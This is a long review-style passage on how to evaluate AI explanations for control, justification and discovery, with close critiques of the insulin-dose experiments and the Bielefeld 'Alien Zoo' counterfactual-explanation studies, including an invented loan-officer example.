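| Discover | Economists who study default | Study past loans with the model, then judge new borrowers without it | The same loans and the model's predictions | Correct judgements about the new borrowers | Economists judge better than the comparison group once both work alone |

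If researchers in a justification study measured only whether people accept a decision, they would count a persuasive defence of an unfair refusal as a success. They therefore need to include some unsound decisions and have a standard for identifying them.

A control study must include cases that the model gets wrong. If all the advice is right, an officer who approves everything without reading it looks as good as a careful one. Recording what people would have decided alone also helps. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often did not read explanations in detail, and argues that researchers can test the effect of an explanation's content only where the AI's suggestion differs from a person's immediate choice.

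A discovery study must test people on new cases after removing the AI. If the model is right about 80 of 100 borrowers and its predictions stay on the screen, a participant can score 80% by copying them. The comparison group should see the predictions without explanations during the learning phase, because people can learn from outputs alone, as Go players did from AlphaGo's moves.

The researcher also has to decide whether the right answer in the discovery test is what the model would predict or what the borrower did. Someone who has learned to imitate this model perfectly would score 100% against the model's predictions but only 80% against what borrowers did. Only scoring against what borrowers did measures knowledge of borrowers rather than knowledge of the model.

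### Discovery at each level

In an application-grounded study of discovery, teams of economists might spend several weeks studying real loan records. Nobody would know the right answers beforehand, but the researchers could hold back the most recent loans, ask each team to write down its hypotheses, and count how many hold for those loans. This would test whether the patterns persist, but not whether they are causal. To learn whether lower repayments prevent default, a lender might have to offer them to randomly chosen borrowers. There would probably be only a few teams, so one unusually good team could determine the result.

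For a human-grounded version, the researchers could invent borrowers who default according to a rule, such as whenever the loan exceeds half their income. Lay people would study some of these borrowers with the model's help and then judge new ones without it. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* reports a study of this kind about imaginary aliens. The researchers can mark answers easily because they know the rule. However, an invented rule may be simpler than any real pattern, and participants can't use an economist's knowledge to reject a false pattern.

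For a functionally-grounded test, a program could build the same rule into artificial records, train a model on them, and check whether the explanations name loan size and income. This tests whether the explanations contain the necessary information, but not whether anyone would learn the rule from them.

Language models can also stand in for the learners. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave fourteen of them a version of an experiment that had taught people about blood alcohol. The real formula was probably in the models' training data, so the researchers replaced it with invented relationships between features called x1, x2 and so on. For eight models, the three conditions (counterfactual explanations, causal explanations and none) ranked in the same order as in the human averages. A random ranking would match one time in six, so the result is encouraging, but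 it is weaker evidence than eight independent matches because nine of the fourteen models came from two companies. Kenny and colleagues recommend such tests as a complement to user studies, for example to choose which explanations to try on people.

### One data set, three verdicts

The following numbers are invented. Loan officers decide on 100 applications with advice from a model that is right on 80 of them. Each officer either follows the advice or does the opposite. One group sees explanations and the other doesn't.

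| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice when it is right (80 cases) | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) |
| Follow the advice when it is wrong (20 cases) | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
| Follow the advice overall | 74% | 92% |
| Decide correctly | 74% | 80% |
| Catch the model's errors | 50% | 20% |

Officers decide correctly when they follow right advice or override wrong advice. They do so in 64 + 10 = 74 cases without explanations and in 76 + 4 = 80 cases with them.

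If a bank wants its staff to accept the model's decisions, these explanations succeed, because agreement rises by 18 percentage points. If it wants more correct decisions, the gain is only six points, to 80%, which officers would also have scored by following the model every time. If the purpose is control, the explanations fail, because officers now miss 16 of the 20 errors instead of 10. The data don't show whether the explanations help with improvement, because nobody changed the model, or with discovery, because nobody worked without the model.

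Even the benefit of more correct decisions depends partly on how harmful each kind of mistake is judged to be, which the percentages don't show. The explanations prevent 12 mistaken overrides but lead people to miss six more errors, so they do more harm than good if missing an error is more than twice as harmful as overriding good advice.

The other is the share of test cases that the model gets right. In this example, explanations add 15 correct decisions per 100 cases of right advice and remove 30 per 100 cases of wrong advice. The effects cancel when the model is right two thirds of the time. In the mix that Cau and Spano used, the model was right in five cases out of eight. If officers behaved as before, the invented explanations would lower the share of correct decisions in that mix from about 69% to 67%. Including extra errors is good practice in a control study, but researchers should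 report results for right and wrong advice separately so that readers can combine the two rates in the proportion they expect in real use.

### Advice from two experiments on insulin

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) found a similar gap between agreement and accuracy with real participants when it tested explanations of advice about insulin. Participants imagined having type 1 diabetes and chose a higher or lower dose than usual before a meal. A fictitious system advised them based on factors such as planned exercise and hours of sleep. One group saw rules stating what would have changed the advice. A second group saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been correct and one where the opposite advice had been correct. A third group saw no explanation.

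The paper also gives advice on designing user studies, in three parts. The first concerns constructs, the qualities an experiment tries to measure, such as understanding. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend defining the purpose of an explanation as a construct and drawing a diagram of what should affect what. In their own diagram, explanations could improve decisions by helping people understand the system, or worsen them by persuading people to follow it when it was wrong. A study that measured only the final decisions might miss both effects if they cancelled out.

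Their second set of recommendations covers the setting and the use case (the situation and task). Researchers should choose participants who suit the purpose and say how realistic the task is. The paper suggests using Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels to describe this realism. The team recruited people without diabetes because patients vary in what they know about the disease and may hold misconceptions. They classed their study as human-grounded and warned against using it to design a real system for patients.

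They advise combining subjective and objective measures where possible. They also suggest checking for biases, such as one type of explanation simply looking better on the screen, and not drawing participants' attention to the explanations.

The team ran two experiments with 45 people each. To measure understanding, they showed participants 18 situations with the system's advice, then asked them to predict the advice in 30 new situations and pick which of three factors had decided it. Participants who had seen rules were significantly better at picking the factor, but neither type of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice. The comparison group already picked the right factor nearly 70% of the time, against 33% by chance, so the task may have been too intuitive for explanations to help much.

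People who saw rules also rated their understanding of the system higher than people who saw no explanation did. Across all participants, though, these ratings had almost no correlation with correct predictions (*r* = −0.007) and only a weak, non-significant correlation with picking the right factor (*r* = 0.19). A researcher using only the questionnaire would have concluded that rules improve understanding, without learning that the improvement didn't extend to predicting what the system would do.

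The other experiment measured decisions, and the system's advice was right only two thirds of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, the correct rule called for a lower dose with more than 17 minutes of planned exercise, but the system's threshold was 20 minutes. Participants got feedback on 18 practice decisions and then made 30 more with the advice and any explanation still in view. Both types of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

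If people follow advice more often without deciding better, some of the extra agreement must be with wrong advice. The paper draws that conclusion but reports only overall agreement, not agreement with right and wrong advice separately. With about fifteen people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in decisions. The evidence that explanations persuaded people is therefore stronger than the evidence that explanations did not improve decisions.

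The designs fit different purposes. The experiment on understanding removed the advice before the test, as a study of discovery should, although participants could discover only how the system worked. The experiment on decisions kept the advice and included errors, as a study of control should.

### Deciding what to measure

More recent guidance ties measures to purposes more explicitly. Kenny and colleagues define a score for each purpose by asking what should be better after someone has used an explanation. If φ is a measure of performance, such as accuracy, and a plus sign means "after using the explanation", the scores for three purposes are the average values of:

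- φ(AI⁺) for improving a model, where AI⁺ is the model after a developer has changed it
- φ(H⁺) for teaching people, where H⁺ is the person working independently
- φ(HAI⁺) for helping people decide when to rely on a system, where HAI⁺ is the person and the system working together

These correspond closely to improvement, discovery and control. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues for the American defence research agency DARPA, had already urged researchers to evaluate people and machines as a team, and suggested bug-finding as a promising task.

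Kenny and colleagues have no separate score for justification. Their nearest equivalent measures advice given to people affected by a decision, such as rejected applicants. It multiplies whether each person follows the advice by how much they benefit, then averages the results. Suppose 60% of applicants follow advice worth £1,000 to each of them, and 20% follow advice worth £4,000. The averages are £600 and £800, so the less popular advice does more good, but neither figure would show whether the original refusals were fair.

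Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from a decision instead of a list of purposes. Before running a study, researchers should specify the actions people can take, the facts they are uncertain about, and the value of each outcome. The value of the explanation is people's average result with it minus their average result without it. In the invented loan example, the difference is six points if all mistakes are equally bad, but it is negative if missed errors are three times as bad as mistaken overrides.

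Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. It contains no new information about the case, so it can help only people who don't fully use the information they have. They therefore recommend first testing people without explanations, to see how far they fall short of the best possible performance. The insulin study might have benefited from such a pilot, given how well its comparison group picked the decisive factor.

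This approach suits control better than discovery. The ideal decision-maker in the proof already knows how inputs relate to outcomes, which is what an economist studying default wants to find out. Researchers can still use the approach if they planted the rule themselves, but in real discovery they may not know in advance which facts are in question.

The choice of comparison group also matters. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points over no explanation, but highlighting random words raised it by about 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the content of the explanation. In a study of discovery, a group that sees uninformative explanations would help to show how much people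 learn from an explanation's content, beyond the effect of merely having one.

Such a group is even more useful when researchers measure satisfaction. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will make people more satisfied than no explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment that measured both satisfaction and performance as people chose when to claim Social Security, the American state pension. Some participants saw no explanations, some saw explanations they could act on, and some saw placebic ones, which look like reasons but contain no useful information. A placebic explanation of a loan refusal might be that the application did not meet the model's criteria for approval.

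*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), based on a study with 14 participants in medicine and education, recommends that designers state what they expect users to do with an explanation and then test whether users do it. For example, a bank might expect loan officers to ask for proof of income when an explanation shows that the model relied on a doubtful figure. It could then compare how often officers ask with and without the explanation, and check whether they ask in the right cases.

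## Do explanations help novices discover a hidden rule?

In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Ulrike Kuhl, André Artelt and Barbara Hammer of Bielefeld University tested whether counterfactual explanations help players of their online game work out which plants make a pack of imaginary aliens grow. Players who saw counterfactuals grew larger packs than players who saw none, under both a difficult rule and an easier one, but it is less clear how much of the rule they understood.

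Kuhl and colleagues class the study as a human-grounded test of explaining to discover. They also describe the players' task as counterfactual simulation, although players choose their next feeding instead of saying what would have changed the result of the last one.

### Why the researchers invented a world

The game's world is invented and nobody has experience of feeding aliens, so a player who is right about the plants must have learned it during the game or guessed well. In a study about loans, one participant might have worked in a bank and another might hold mistaken beliefs about credit, and either could affect the results more than the explanations do. Van der Waa and colleagues recruited people without diabetes for their insulin study for the same reason, and the Bielefeld team followed their design advice closely.

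The setting also makes recruitment easy, because anyone can take part as a novice zookeeper. Kuhl and colleagues collected data from 90 people in five days, but they acknowledge that results from this setting may not carry over to other tasks, subject areas or kinds of people.

The Alien Zoo is an invented world, but its explanations came from a real model. A program computed each counterfactual from the player's own choice. In some earlier experiments, including the insulin study, researchers wrote the explanations by hand, which gives them complete control over what participants see but leaves out the odd or unhelpful explanations that a real method sometimes produces.

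### A round of the game

A player starts with a pack of 20 aliens, called shubs, and five plants, shown as leaves of different colours. For each feeding, the player chooses zero to six leaves of each plant, so there are 7⁵ = 16,807 possible feedings. A decision tree predicts how well the pack will grow, and the game converts the prediction into a change of −10 to +10 aliens. The pack can't fall below two, so two of the worst feedings take a new player to the minimum.

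Players feed the pack 12 times. After every second feeding, they see a summary of their last two choices and what happened to the pack. The no-explanation group gets only this summary. The other group also gets a counterfactual for each choice, showing a feeding that would have led to a better result. The program looks for one that changes the player's choice only slightly, which *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* calls the closest counterfactual. If the choice was already about as good as possible, the player learns that instead.

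Here is an invented feeding with its counterfactual:

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 | Plant 4 | Plant 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's choice | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 | The pack shrinks from 20 to 10 |
| Counterfactual | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | The pack would have grown |

Only plant 4 differs, so the player can infer that it matters and that four leaves are too many, at least in this combination. Suppose she then keeps plant 4 at two leaves but cuts plant 2 from five leaves to two. If the next counterfactual raises plant 2 again, she can infer a second part of the rule, that more of plant 2 is better.

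In this example the pack also needs at least four leaves of plant 5, and she could still miss this third part because she happened to choose five. As long as she keeps choosing five, there is no reason for a counterfactual to change plant 5, and she could reach the best possible feeding without learning that the plant matters. If she had chosen too little of plant 5 and too much of plant 4, the counterfactual would have changed both. A player who doesn't know that the program looks for small changes couldn't tell whether both changes were necessary.

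Kuhl and colleagues also argue that a handful of counterfactuals is unlikely to give anyone an accurate picture of the whole system, because each one shows how to change a single result.

### The two rules

The researchers ran two experiments that differed mainly in the hidden rule:

- **Three-plant rule (Experiment 1):** growth rises steadily as plant 2 goes from one leaf to five, but only if the feeding has one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four leaves of plant 5.
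- **Two-plant rule (Experiment 2):** growth rises in the same way with plant 2, but only if the feeding has one or two leaves of plant 4. Plant 5 doesn't matter.

Under both rules, plants 1 and 3 have no effect, and the pattern breaks at six leaves of plant 2, so players can't succeed just by choosing the maximum.

The decision tree for each rule was trained on artificial records and reproduced the rule imperfectly. On test data, the trees accounted for about 89% of the variation in growth. Because the tree determines both the pack size and the counterfactuals, success in the game measures how well a player handles the model. Only the questions after the game are about the rule itself.

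The three-plant rule is hard to find by chance. If a player picks each number of leaves at random, the chance of one or two leaves of plant 4 is 2/7, and the chance of four or more leaves of plant 5 is 3/7. The chance of meeting both conditions is

2/7 × 3/7 = 6/49, or about 12%.

Under the two-plant rule, only the condition on plant 4 applies, so the chance is 2/7, or about 29%. Over 12 random feedings, a player would meet the conditions about 1.5 times on average under the three-plant rule and 3.4 times under the two-plant rule.

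Strong growth requires both meeting the conditions and feeding plenty of plant 2. A random feeding has a 3.5% chance of meeting the conditions and including four or five leaves of plant 2 under the three-plant rule, and an 8.2% chance under the two-plant rule. A player who chose at random for the whole game would have about a 35% chance of making at least one such feeding under the three-plant rule, and about a 64% chance under the two-plant rule.

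People don't choose at random, but even a careful player would struggle without explanations. A natural strategy is to change one plant at a time. Under the three-plant rule, however, 20 in every 49 random feedings break both conditions, and correcting one makes no difference while the other is still broken. The pack also can't shrink below two aliens. At that size, a feeding that would have removed ten aliens from a larger pack looks the same as one that would have removed one, so the player can't tell which choice was better.

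### Who took part and how they did

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 45 people for each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, and randomly assigned them to the two groups. They accepted only workers with the platform's "Masters" qualification and an approval rate of at least 99%. Participants earned $3, and the five who did best in each experiment earned another $1.

The researchers excluded six people from the three-plant experiment. Two had failed both attention checks, which asked how many aliens were in the pack, and four had kept choosing the same feeding without improving. Excluding those four is slightly awkward in a study of learning, because it removes people who failed to learn. But each group lost three people, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. The researchers also excluded two people from the two-plant experiment,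 one for inattention and one for giving uniform answers in the survey.

The table shows the group averages. Knowledge scores run from 0 to 5 and ratings from 1 to 5.

| | Three plants, no explanations | Three plants, counterfactuals | Two plants, no explanations | Two plants, counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Knowledge of which plants matter | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
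| Knowledge of which plants don't matter | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| "The feedback helped me" | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| "I was able to use the feedback" | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Under the three-plant rule, nobody in the no-explanation group had raised their pack above the minimum of two aliens by the twelfth feeding. The average pack in the counterfactual group grew over the game, and the difference between the groups was significant from the ninth feeding onward. Kuhl and colleagues conclude that the counterfactuals made learning possible, not just easier. That conclusion is too strong for a game of 12 feedings, because a random player would probably never have come across a very good feeding in that time. People without explanations might have learned the rule in 50 rounds.

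The researchers had a similar doubt because the no-explanation group had done so badly, so they ran the two-plant experiment to find out whether people ever learn from the summaries alone. Some did this time, but the counterfactual group was still ahead, and the difference was significant from the fifth feeding onward.

Kuhl and colleagues had also expected counterfactuals to make players decide faster as their choices became more automatic. Both groups sped up after the first feeding, with no significant difference between them.

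The ratings favour counterfactuals, but the two groups rated different things. According to the questionnaire in the 2022 preprint of *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, one group rated the overview of its past choices and the other rated the feedback on what would have been better. Players whose packs had collapsed had little reason to find an overview of their unsuccessful choices helpful. Oddly, the group shown only its past choices was no less confident than the counterfactual group that most people would quickly learn to work with the feedback.

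### How much of the rule did players know?

After the game, players answered two questions, one about which plants mattered and one about which didn't. Each had five tick boxes and an "I do not know" option. The researchers counted how many of a player's answers matched the rule. The score seems to count correct boxes out of five, so a player also gets a point for leaving an irrelevant plant unticked. In the experiment with two relevant plants, the averages were 3.0 and 3.2, so the score can't just be the number of relevant plants a player named.

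This makes some uninformed answers look better than they are. In the three-plant experiment, someone who left the first question blank would score two, because leaving plants 1 and 3 unticked is correct. In the two-plant experiment, a blank answer would score three. The no-explanation groups averaged 1.9 and 3.0, respectively. The three-plant group's average and standard error (a measure of how precise the average is) fit only one set of whole-number scores, in which 17 people scored two and two scored one, so most of this group may have ticked nothing.

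The counterfactual group averaged a significantly higher 3.0 in the same experiment, but someone who marked all five plants as relevant would also have scored three. That person could have left every box empty on the question about irrelevant plants and scored three again, close to the group's 3.2. The comparison therefore shows that players with counterfactuals had formed beliefs about the plants, but it is weaker evidence that those beliefs were correct. Scores in this group varied considerably, and some players probably understood much more of the rule than others.

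In the two-plant experiment, the groups' knowledge scores did not differ significantly. Kuhl and colleagues warn against concluding that the groups understood the rule equally well, because the score may be too crude to detect a real difference. Everyone in the counterfactual group identified plant 2 as relevant, compared with 57% of the no-explanation group.

That is a clear success for the counterfactuals, but it also means that the group did poorly on the other four plants. If all 22 players were right about plant 2, they averaged only 2.2 correct answers on the other four, where random guessing would average 2. The no-explanation group averaged about 2.4 on those four, possibly because it ticked fewer boxes. Players with counterfactuals had learned which plant to increase, but there is no evidence in the scores that they had also learned which other plant it depended on.

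The counterfactuals may have been part of the problem. An overly complex decision tree picks up accidental patterns, and its counterfactuals can then change plants that have no effect. Kuhl and colleagues limited the size of their trees for this reason, but they accept that some counterfactuals may still have changed irrelevant plants. They also can't rule out that some players settled on a wrong idea early and then looked only for evidence for it.

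### Copying the suggested feeding

Each counterfactual gives all the numbers a player needs to do better at the next feeding, so the player can copy them without understanding why they work. Players also have a reason to copy, since the bonus depends on the number of aliens and not on knowing the rule. Copying is reliable because the counterfactuals are based on the same model that determines whether the pack grows.

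Copying takes some effort. The player has to remember the suggested numbers or write them down, because the leaf counters return to zero before each feeding and the feeding screen repeats her last choice. The timing is also weak evidence that players did not all copy from the start. The three-plant groups first differed significantly at the ninth feeding, after players had received up to eight counterfactuals. If everyone had copied and the suggested feedings made packs grow, the gap should have appeared sooner, although small groups can hide an early difference.

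The knowledge scores are the best evidence that players learned something beyond a recipe, but they mainly show that players noticed plant 2. A player who copied several counterfactuals could easily notice that they tended to include a lot of one colour.

A better test would come after the game, without counterfactuals or feedback. Researchers could show pairs of new feedings and ask which would make the pack grow. Suppose both have four leaves of plant 2 and five of plant 5, but one has a single leaf of plant 4 and the other has three. A player who knows the rule would chothe feeding with one leaf of plant 4. A player who has only memorised a recipe with two leaves of plant 4 would have to guess, since both feedings are one leaf away from it. Stopping the counterfactuals for the last few rounds would be easier to arrange but less informative, because players could keep entering a recipe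 they remembered.

### More information for one group

The counterfactual group also saw more examples. Before the twelfth feeding, every player had seen the results of 11 of their own choices. Players in the counterfactual group had seen up to ten other feedings too, and knew that each would have beaten one of theirs. The no-explanation group received nothing in place of these examples, so the experiment can't show whether the counterfactuals helped because they were tailored to the player's choices or because any ten good examples would have helped.

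To find out, researchers could show the comparison group ten successful feedings unrelated to the player's own choices. If players with counterfactuals still did better, the advantage would come from seeing a small change to their own choice. If the groups did equally well, players would learn as much from a list of good feedings as from an explanation.

This matters more for Kuhl and colleagues' conclusion that counterfactuals are an intuitive and meaningful way to explain a model than it does for someone designing a training program. The designer may only want to know whether adding counterfactuals is worthwhile, and within the game it was.

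A later experiment with the same game bears on both objections. Kuhl reports in AIhub's interview *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023) that players who were told what would have been better outperformed players who were told what would have been worse. Both kinds of counterfactual add information, so the amount of information can't be the whole explanation. But players have no reason to copy a worse feeding, so copying could still account for the difference.

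### Why did an earlier experiment find no benefit?

In 2009 Lim, Dey and Avrahami published an experiment in which people learned about an abstract system with inputs A, B and C and outputs a and b. According to Kuhl and colleagues, what-if explanations, which let people explore how changing the inputs affected the output, helped no more in this task than having no explanation. Participants did consistently better on several measures only when they were told why the system had behaved as it did.

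Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the results differ because feeding aliens to make a pack grow is more engaging than working with letters, and because the Alien Zoo is interactive. Its players alternate between acting and getting feedback, whereas participants in the 2009 experiment went through one explanation after another and then took a separate test. Education research has found that people understand more deeply when they do something than when they study passively. The team therefore recommends that future studies use interactive tasks with a clear goal.

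Both reasons are plausible, but neither experiment tested them. An engaging or familiar setting is probably not enough. Kuhl and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2022), in which people performed similarly with and without counterfactuals, whether the task was about farming or abstract.

The explanations also differed. With a what-if explanation, people have to think of a useful change themselves, whereas the counterfactuals in the Alien Zoo show them one that would have worked. This could make counterfactuals better for teaching, or just easier to copy.

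The separate test in the 2009 experiment may be the most important difference. It measured what people had retained, while the Alien Zoo keeps supplying new suggestions during the feedings that count as the test. The Alien Zoo players might therefore have done worse on a test like the one in 2009. Studying explanations passively may also have taught the 2009 participants little, as the Bielefeld team believes.

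## Which counterfactual explanations help people discover?

Players in the Alien Zoo fed their packs better with counterfactuals than without. But every bad feeding has many better alternatives, so the program has to choose which to show. It could pick the most similar or the most typical, give a range, show a worse feeding instead of a better one, or let the player guide the search. Researchers have compared several of these options, and those that raised people's scores did not always help them learn more about the rule.

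### How a program chooses a counterfactual

Many methods build on a formula from Wachter and colleagues. In the version given in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, the counterfactual is the input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · θ(x′, x)

- x is the original input, such as the player's feeding, and x′ is a possible alternative.
- h is the model, so h(x′) is its output for the alternative.
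- y′ is the wanted output, such as a growing pack.
- ℓ is the loss, a penalty for missing the wanted output.
- θ is the distance between the alternative and the original.
- C is a positive number that sets how much distance counts compared with missing the wanted output.

The distance can give each feature its own weight. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the size of each change by how much that feature usually varies, then adding up the results. Otherwise a £1,000 change in income would count a thousand times as much as a one-year change in credit history. Adding up the changes also favours counterfactuals that alter few features.

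The formula gives the closest counterfactual. To find a plausible one, the program minimises the same sum but considers only alternatives x′ in a set P of realistic inputs. P might cover regions where many real cases lie, or contain only the cases in the training data.

Suppose a pack grows if it gets plenty of plant 2 and either 1–2 leaves of plant 4 or at least 4 leaves of plant 5. Let the loss be 0 if the pack grows and 100 if it doesn't, let C be 1, and let the distance be the number of leaves changed.

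| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 | Plant 4 | Plant 5 | Loss | Distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's choice | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Alternative 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternative 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Alternative 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Alternative 1 is the closest counterfactual. Only plant 5 differs, so the player can infer that it matters, but she learns nothing about plant 4. If alternative 3 is the nearest successful feeding in the training data, it becomes the plausible counterfactual. It changes three plants, and the player can't tell from the explanation that only the extra leaf of plant 5 makes a difference.

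### Why ask for plausibility?

*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) argued that the closest counterfactual can be useless or even offensive as advice. For example, a life insurer using one might tell a severely disabled applicant to do more sport. The closest counterfactual may also lie where the model had few cases to learn from, and models tend to be less reliable there. The FACE method links similar cases in the data into a network, then looks for a short route from the applicant to a successful case through regions with many cases. The applicant gets a goal that people like them have reached, and a series of realistic steps towards it.

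This method is for people who want to change a decision, but the worry about reliability also applies to discovery. If no real borrower resembles the counterfactual, an economist could mistake the model's guess about such a person for a fact about borrowers. But real cases usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it harder to see which difference matters.

### Closest against plausible

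*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, by the Bielefeld team behind the Alien Zoo, compared closest counterfactuals with plausible ones, which came from the training data. The team recruited 100 people online and randomly assigned each to see one kind. They expected the plausible ones to help more, because players would see feedings representative of the data.

The hidden rule was the one in the example, with an "or" between the conditions on plants 4 and 5. A random feeding meets at least one of them with probability 2/7 + 3/7 − 6/49 = 29/49, or about 59%, compared with 12% in the first Alien Zoo experiment, which required both. Players can also do well knowing about only one of the two plants.

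The result was the opposite of what the team expected. Players who saw closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs at the eleventh and twelfth feedings, by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. Pack sizes did not differ significantly before that. The table shows the average answers after the game, with knowledge scored from 0 to 5 and ratings from 1 to 5.

| | Closest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
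| People analysed | 40 | 34 |
| Knowledge of which plants matter | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Knowledge of which plants don't matter | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| The feedback helped | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Able to use the feedback | 3.8 | 3.6 |

None of these differences is significant. Players in the plausible group scored above the 2.5 expected from random answers on both knowledge questions, while those in the closest group did so only on the question about irrelevant plants. The closest counterfactuals therefore helped people feed the aliens, but there is no sign that they helped people discover more of the rule.

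The team acknowledges that even the difference in pack size needs confirming. In this version of the game, each feeding multiplied the pack's size by a factor between 0 and 2, so a player who found an excellent feeding one round earlier could finish with about twice as many aliens. The team also excluded 26 people for reasons such as inattention, 16 of them from the plausible group.

### Is a similar alternative easier to believe?

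The team bases its explanation on two meanings of "plausible". For a programmer, a counterfactual is plausible if it resembles the data. Psychologists have found that people judge an imagined event more plausible the closer it is to what actually happened. Novices don't know what aliens normally eat, so they can't tell whether a suggested feeding is typical, but they can see how far it is from their own choice. The team adds that a near miss may motivate people to improve, and that larger changes may be harder to take in.

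The experiment didn't test these ideas separately. A simpler possibility is that a small change singles out what matters, as alternative 1 does in the example, whether or not the player finds the change believable. But this effect should also have improved players' knowledge of the plants, and apparently it didn't.

Evidence from other topics gives the similarity account little support. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as plausibility and satisfaction. Across all three topics, the combined ratings barely correlated with distance from the original case or closeness to the training data. People preferred smaller changes for mushrooms, but for obesity they tended to prefer explanations that covered more of the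 features the model relied on. The study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, so it could reliably detect only strong correlations, and it measured opinions, not learning. In a pilot with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the closest counterfactual in about 64% of cases.

The Alien Zoo is also an odd place to test plausibility, because every feeding in it is equally realistic. To make the two kinds of counterfactual differ, the researchers thinned out the training data. They drew one record in 300 from a set that contained every feeding 100 times, so if they drew at random, any given feeding had about a 28% chance of being included. The missing feedings were left out by luck, not because they were unrealistic. In loan records, by contrast, nobody aged 20 has a credit history of 30 years, and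 a counterfactual that suggested one would mislead people. The experiment therefore measured what players lose when a program can use only some of the alternatives, in a setting where that restriction had little benefit. An economist who knows about borrowers might gain more from plausible counterfactuals than the novice players did.

### Better or worse alternatives

A counterfactual can also describe a worse result, such as "your pack would have shrunk if you had added a leaf of plant 4". *For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) compared four groups in an experiment with 161 people. The groups saw better alternatives to their feedings, worse alternatives, a mixture, or no alternatives. The hidden rule was the two-plant rule from the original study, under which growth rises with plant 2 if the feeding has one or two leaves of plant 4.

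Players who saw only better alternatives did best. From the fourth feeding on, their packs were significantly larger than those of players who saw no explanations. They were also significantly larger than the packs of players who saw only worse alternatives from the seventh feeding on, and than the mixed group's from the eighth. The mixed group came second and significantly outperformed the no-explanation group over the last five feedings. Players who saw only worse alternatives did not do significantly better than those who saw no explanations.

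Kuhl and colleagues attribute this pattern to regulatory fit, the match between information and the goal of the person receiving it. The players wanted to improve, and a better alternative shows them how. Psychologists have linked this kind of match to greater motivation and persistence. A worse alternative might leave people content that they hadn't done worse. This account is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure motivation, and the groups' ratings of their feedback did not differ significantly.

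Better and worse alternatives also contain different information. A player whose feeding had nearly the worst possible result learns little from seeing a feeding that would have done slightly worse. Worse alternatives become useful once a player has found a good feeding, because they can show where the rule stops working. They may therefore have been least informative for the players who most needed help.

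Copying could also explain the mixed group's second place, because that group had half as many better alternatives to copy. To find out whether players had learned the rule, the researchers counted correct answers about the relevant and irrelevant plants, out of ten:

| Alternatives shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 |
| Better | 6.6 |
| Mixed | 6.0 |
| Worse | 5.2 |

Only the difference between "better" and "worse" is significant. The no-explanation group's high score is misleading because the researchers dropped "I do not know" answers, which many people in that group had given. Those who remained were probably the most knowledgeable.

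Someone who ticked boxes at random would score five on average, so players who saw worse alternatives had learned almost nothing of what the questions measured. Those who saw better alternatives had learned a little. A player who knew that plant 2 mattered but wrongly thought no other plant did would have scored eight. Better alternatives seem mainly to have shown players good feedings, while teaching them a little of the rule.

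### A range instead of a single case

An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature instead of a single value. For a house with 110 square metres of living space, a single counterfactual might be that the predicted price would be €50,000 lower if the house had 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual might give a range of 90 to 100 square metres.

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices. Everyone first saw 20 houses with the AI's predictions. Three groups also saw either single counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or feature attributions, and a fourth saw no explanations. Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. The paper's conclusion that intervals are superior is stronger than its evidence, because the three types of explanation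 did not differ significantly from each other.

The next 20 houses were a better test of discovery because participants had to estimate both the true price and the AI's prediction before seeing any help. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate, so any benefit from seeing the intervals did not measurably carry over to new houses. However, all participants learned the true price after each estimate in both rounds, and this feedback may have taught them so much about the houses that explanations had little to add.

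### Letting people steer the search

A learner with a hunch about plant 4 might want counterfactuals that change only plant 4. Some programs allow this, and two recent studies examined whether it helps.

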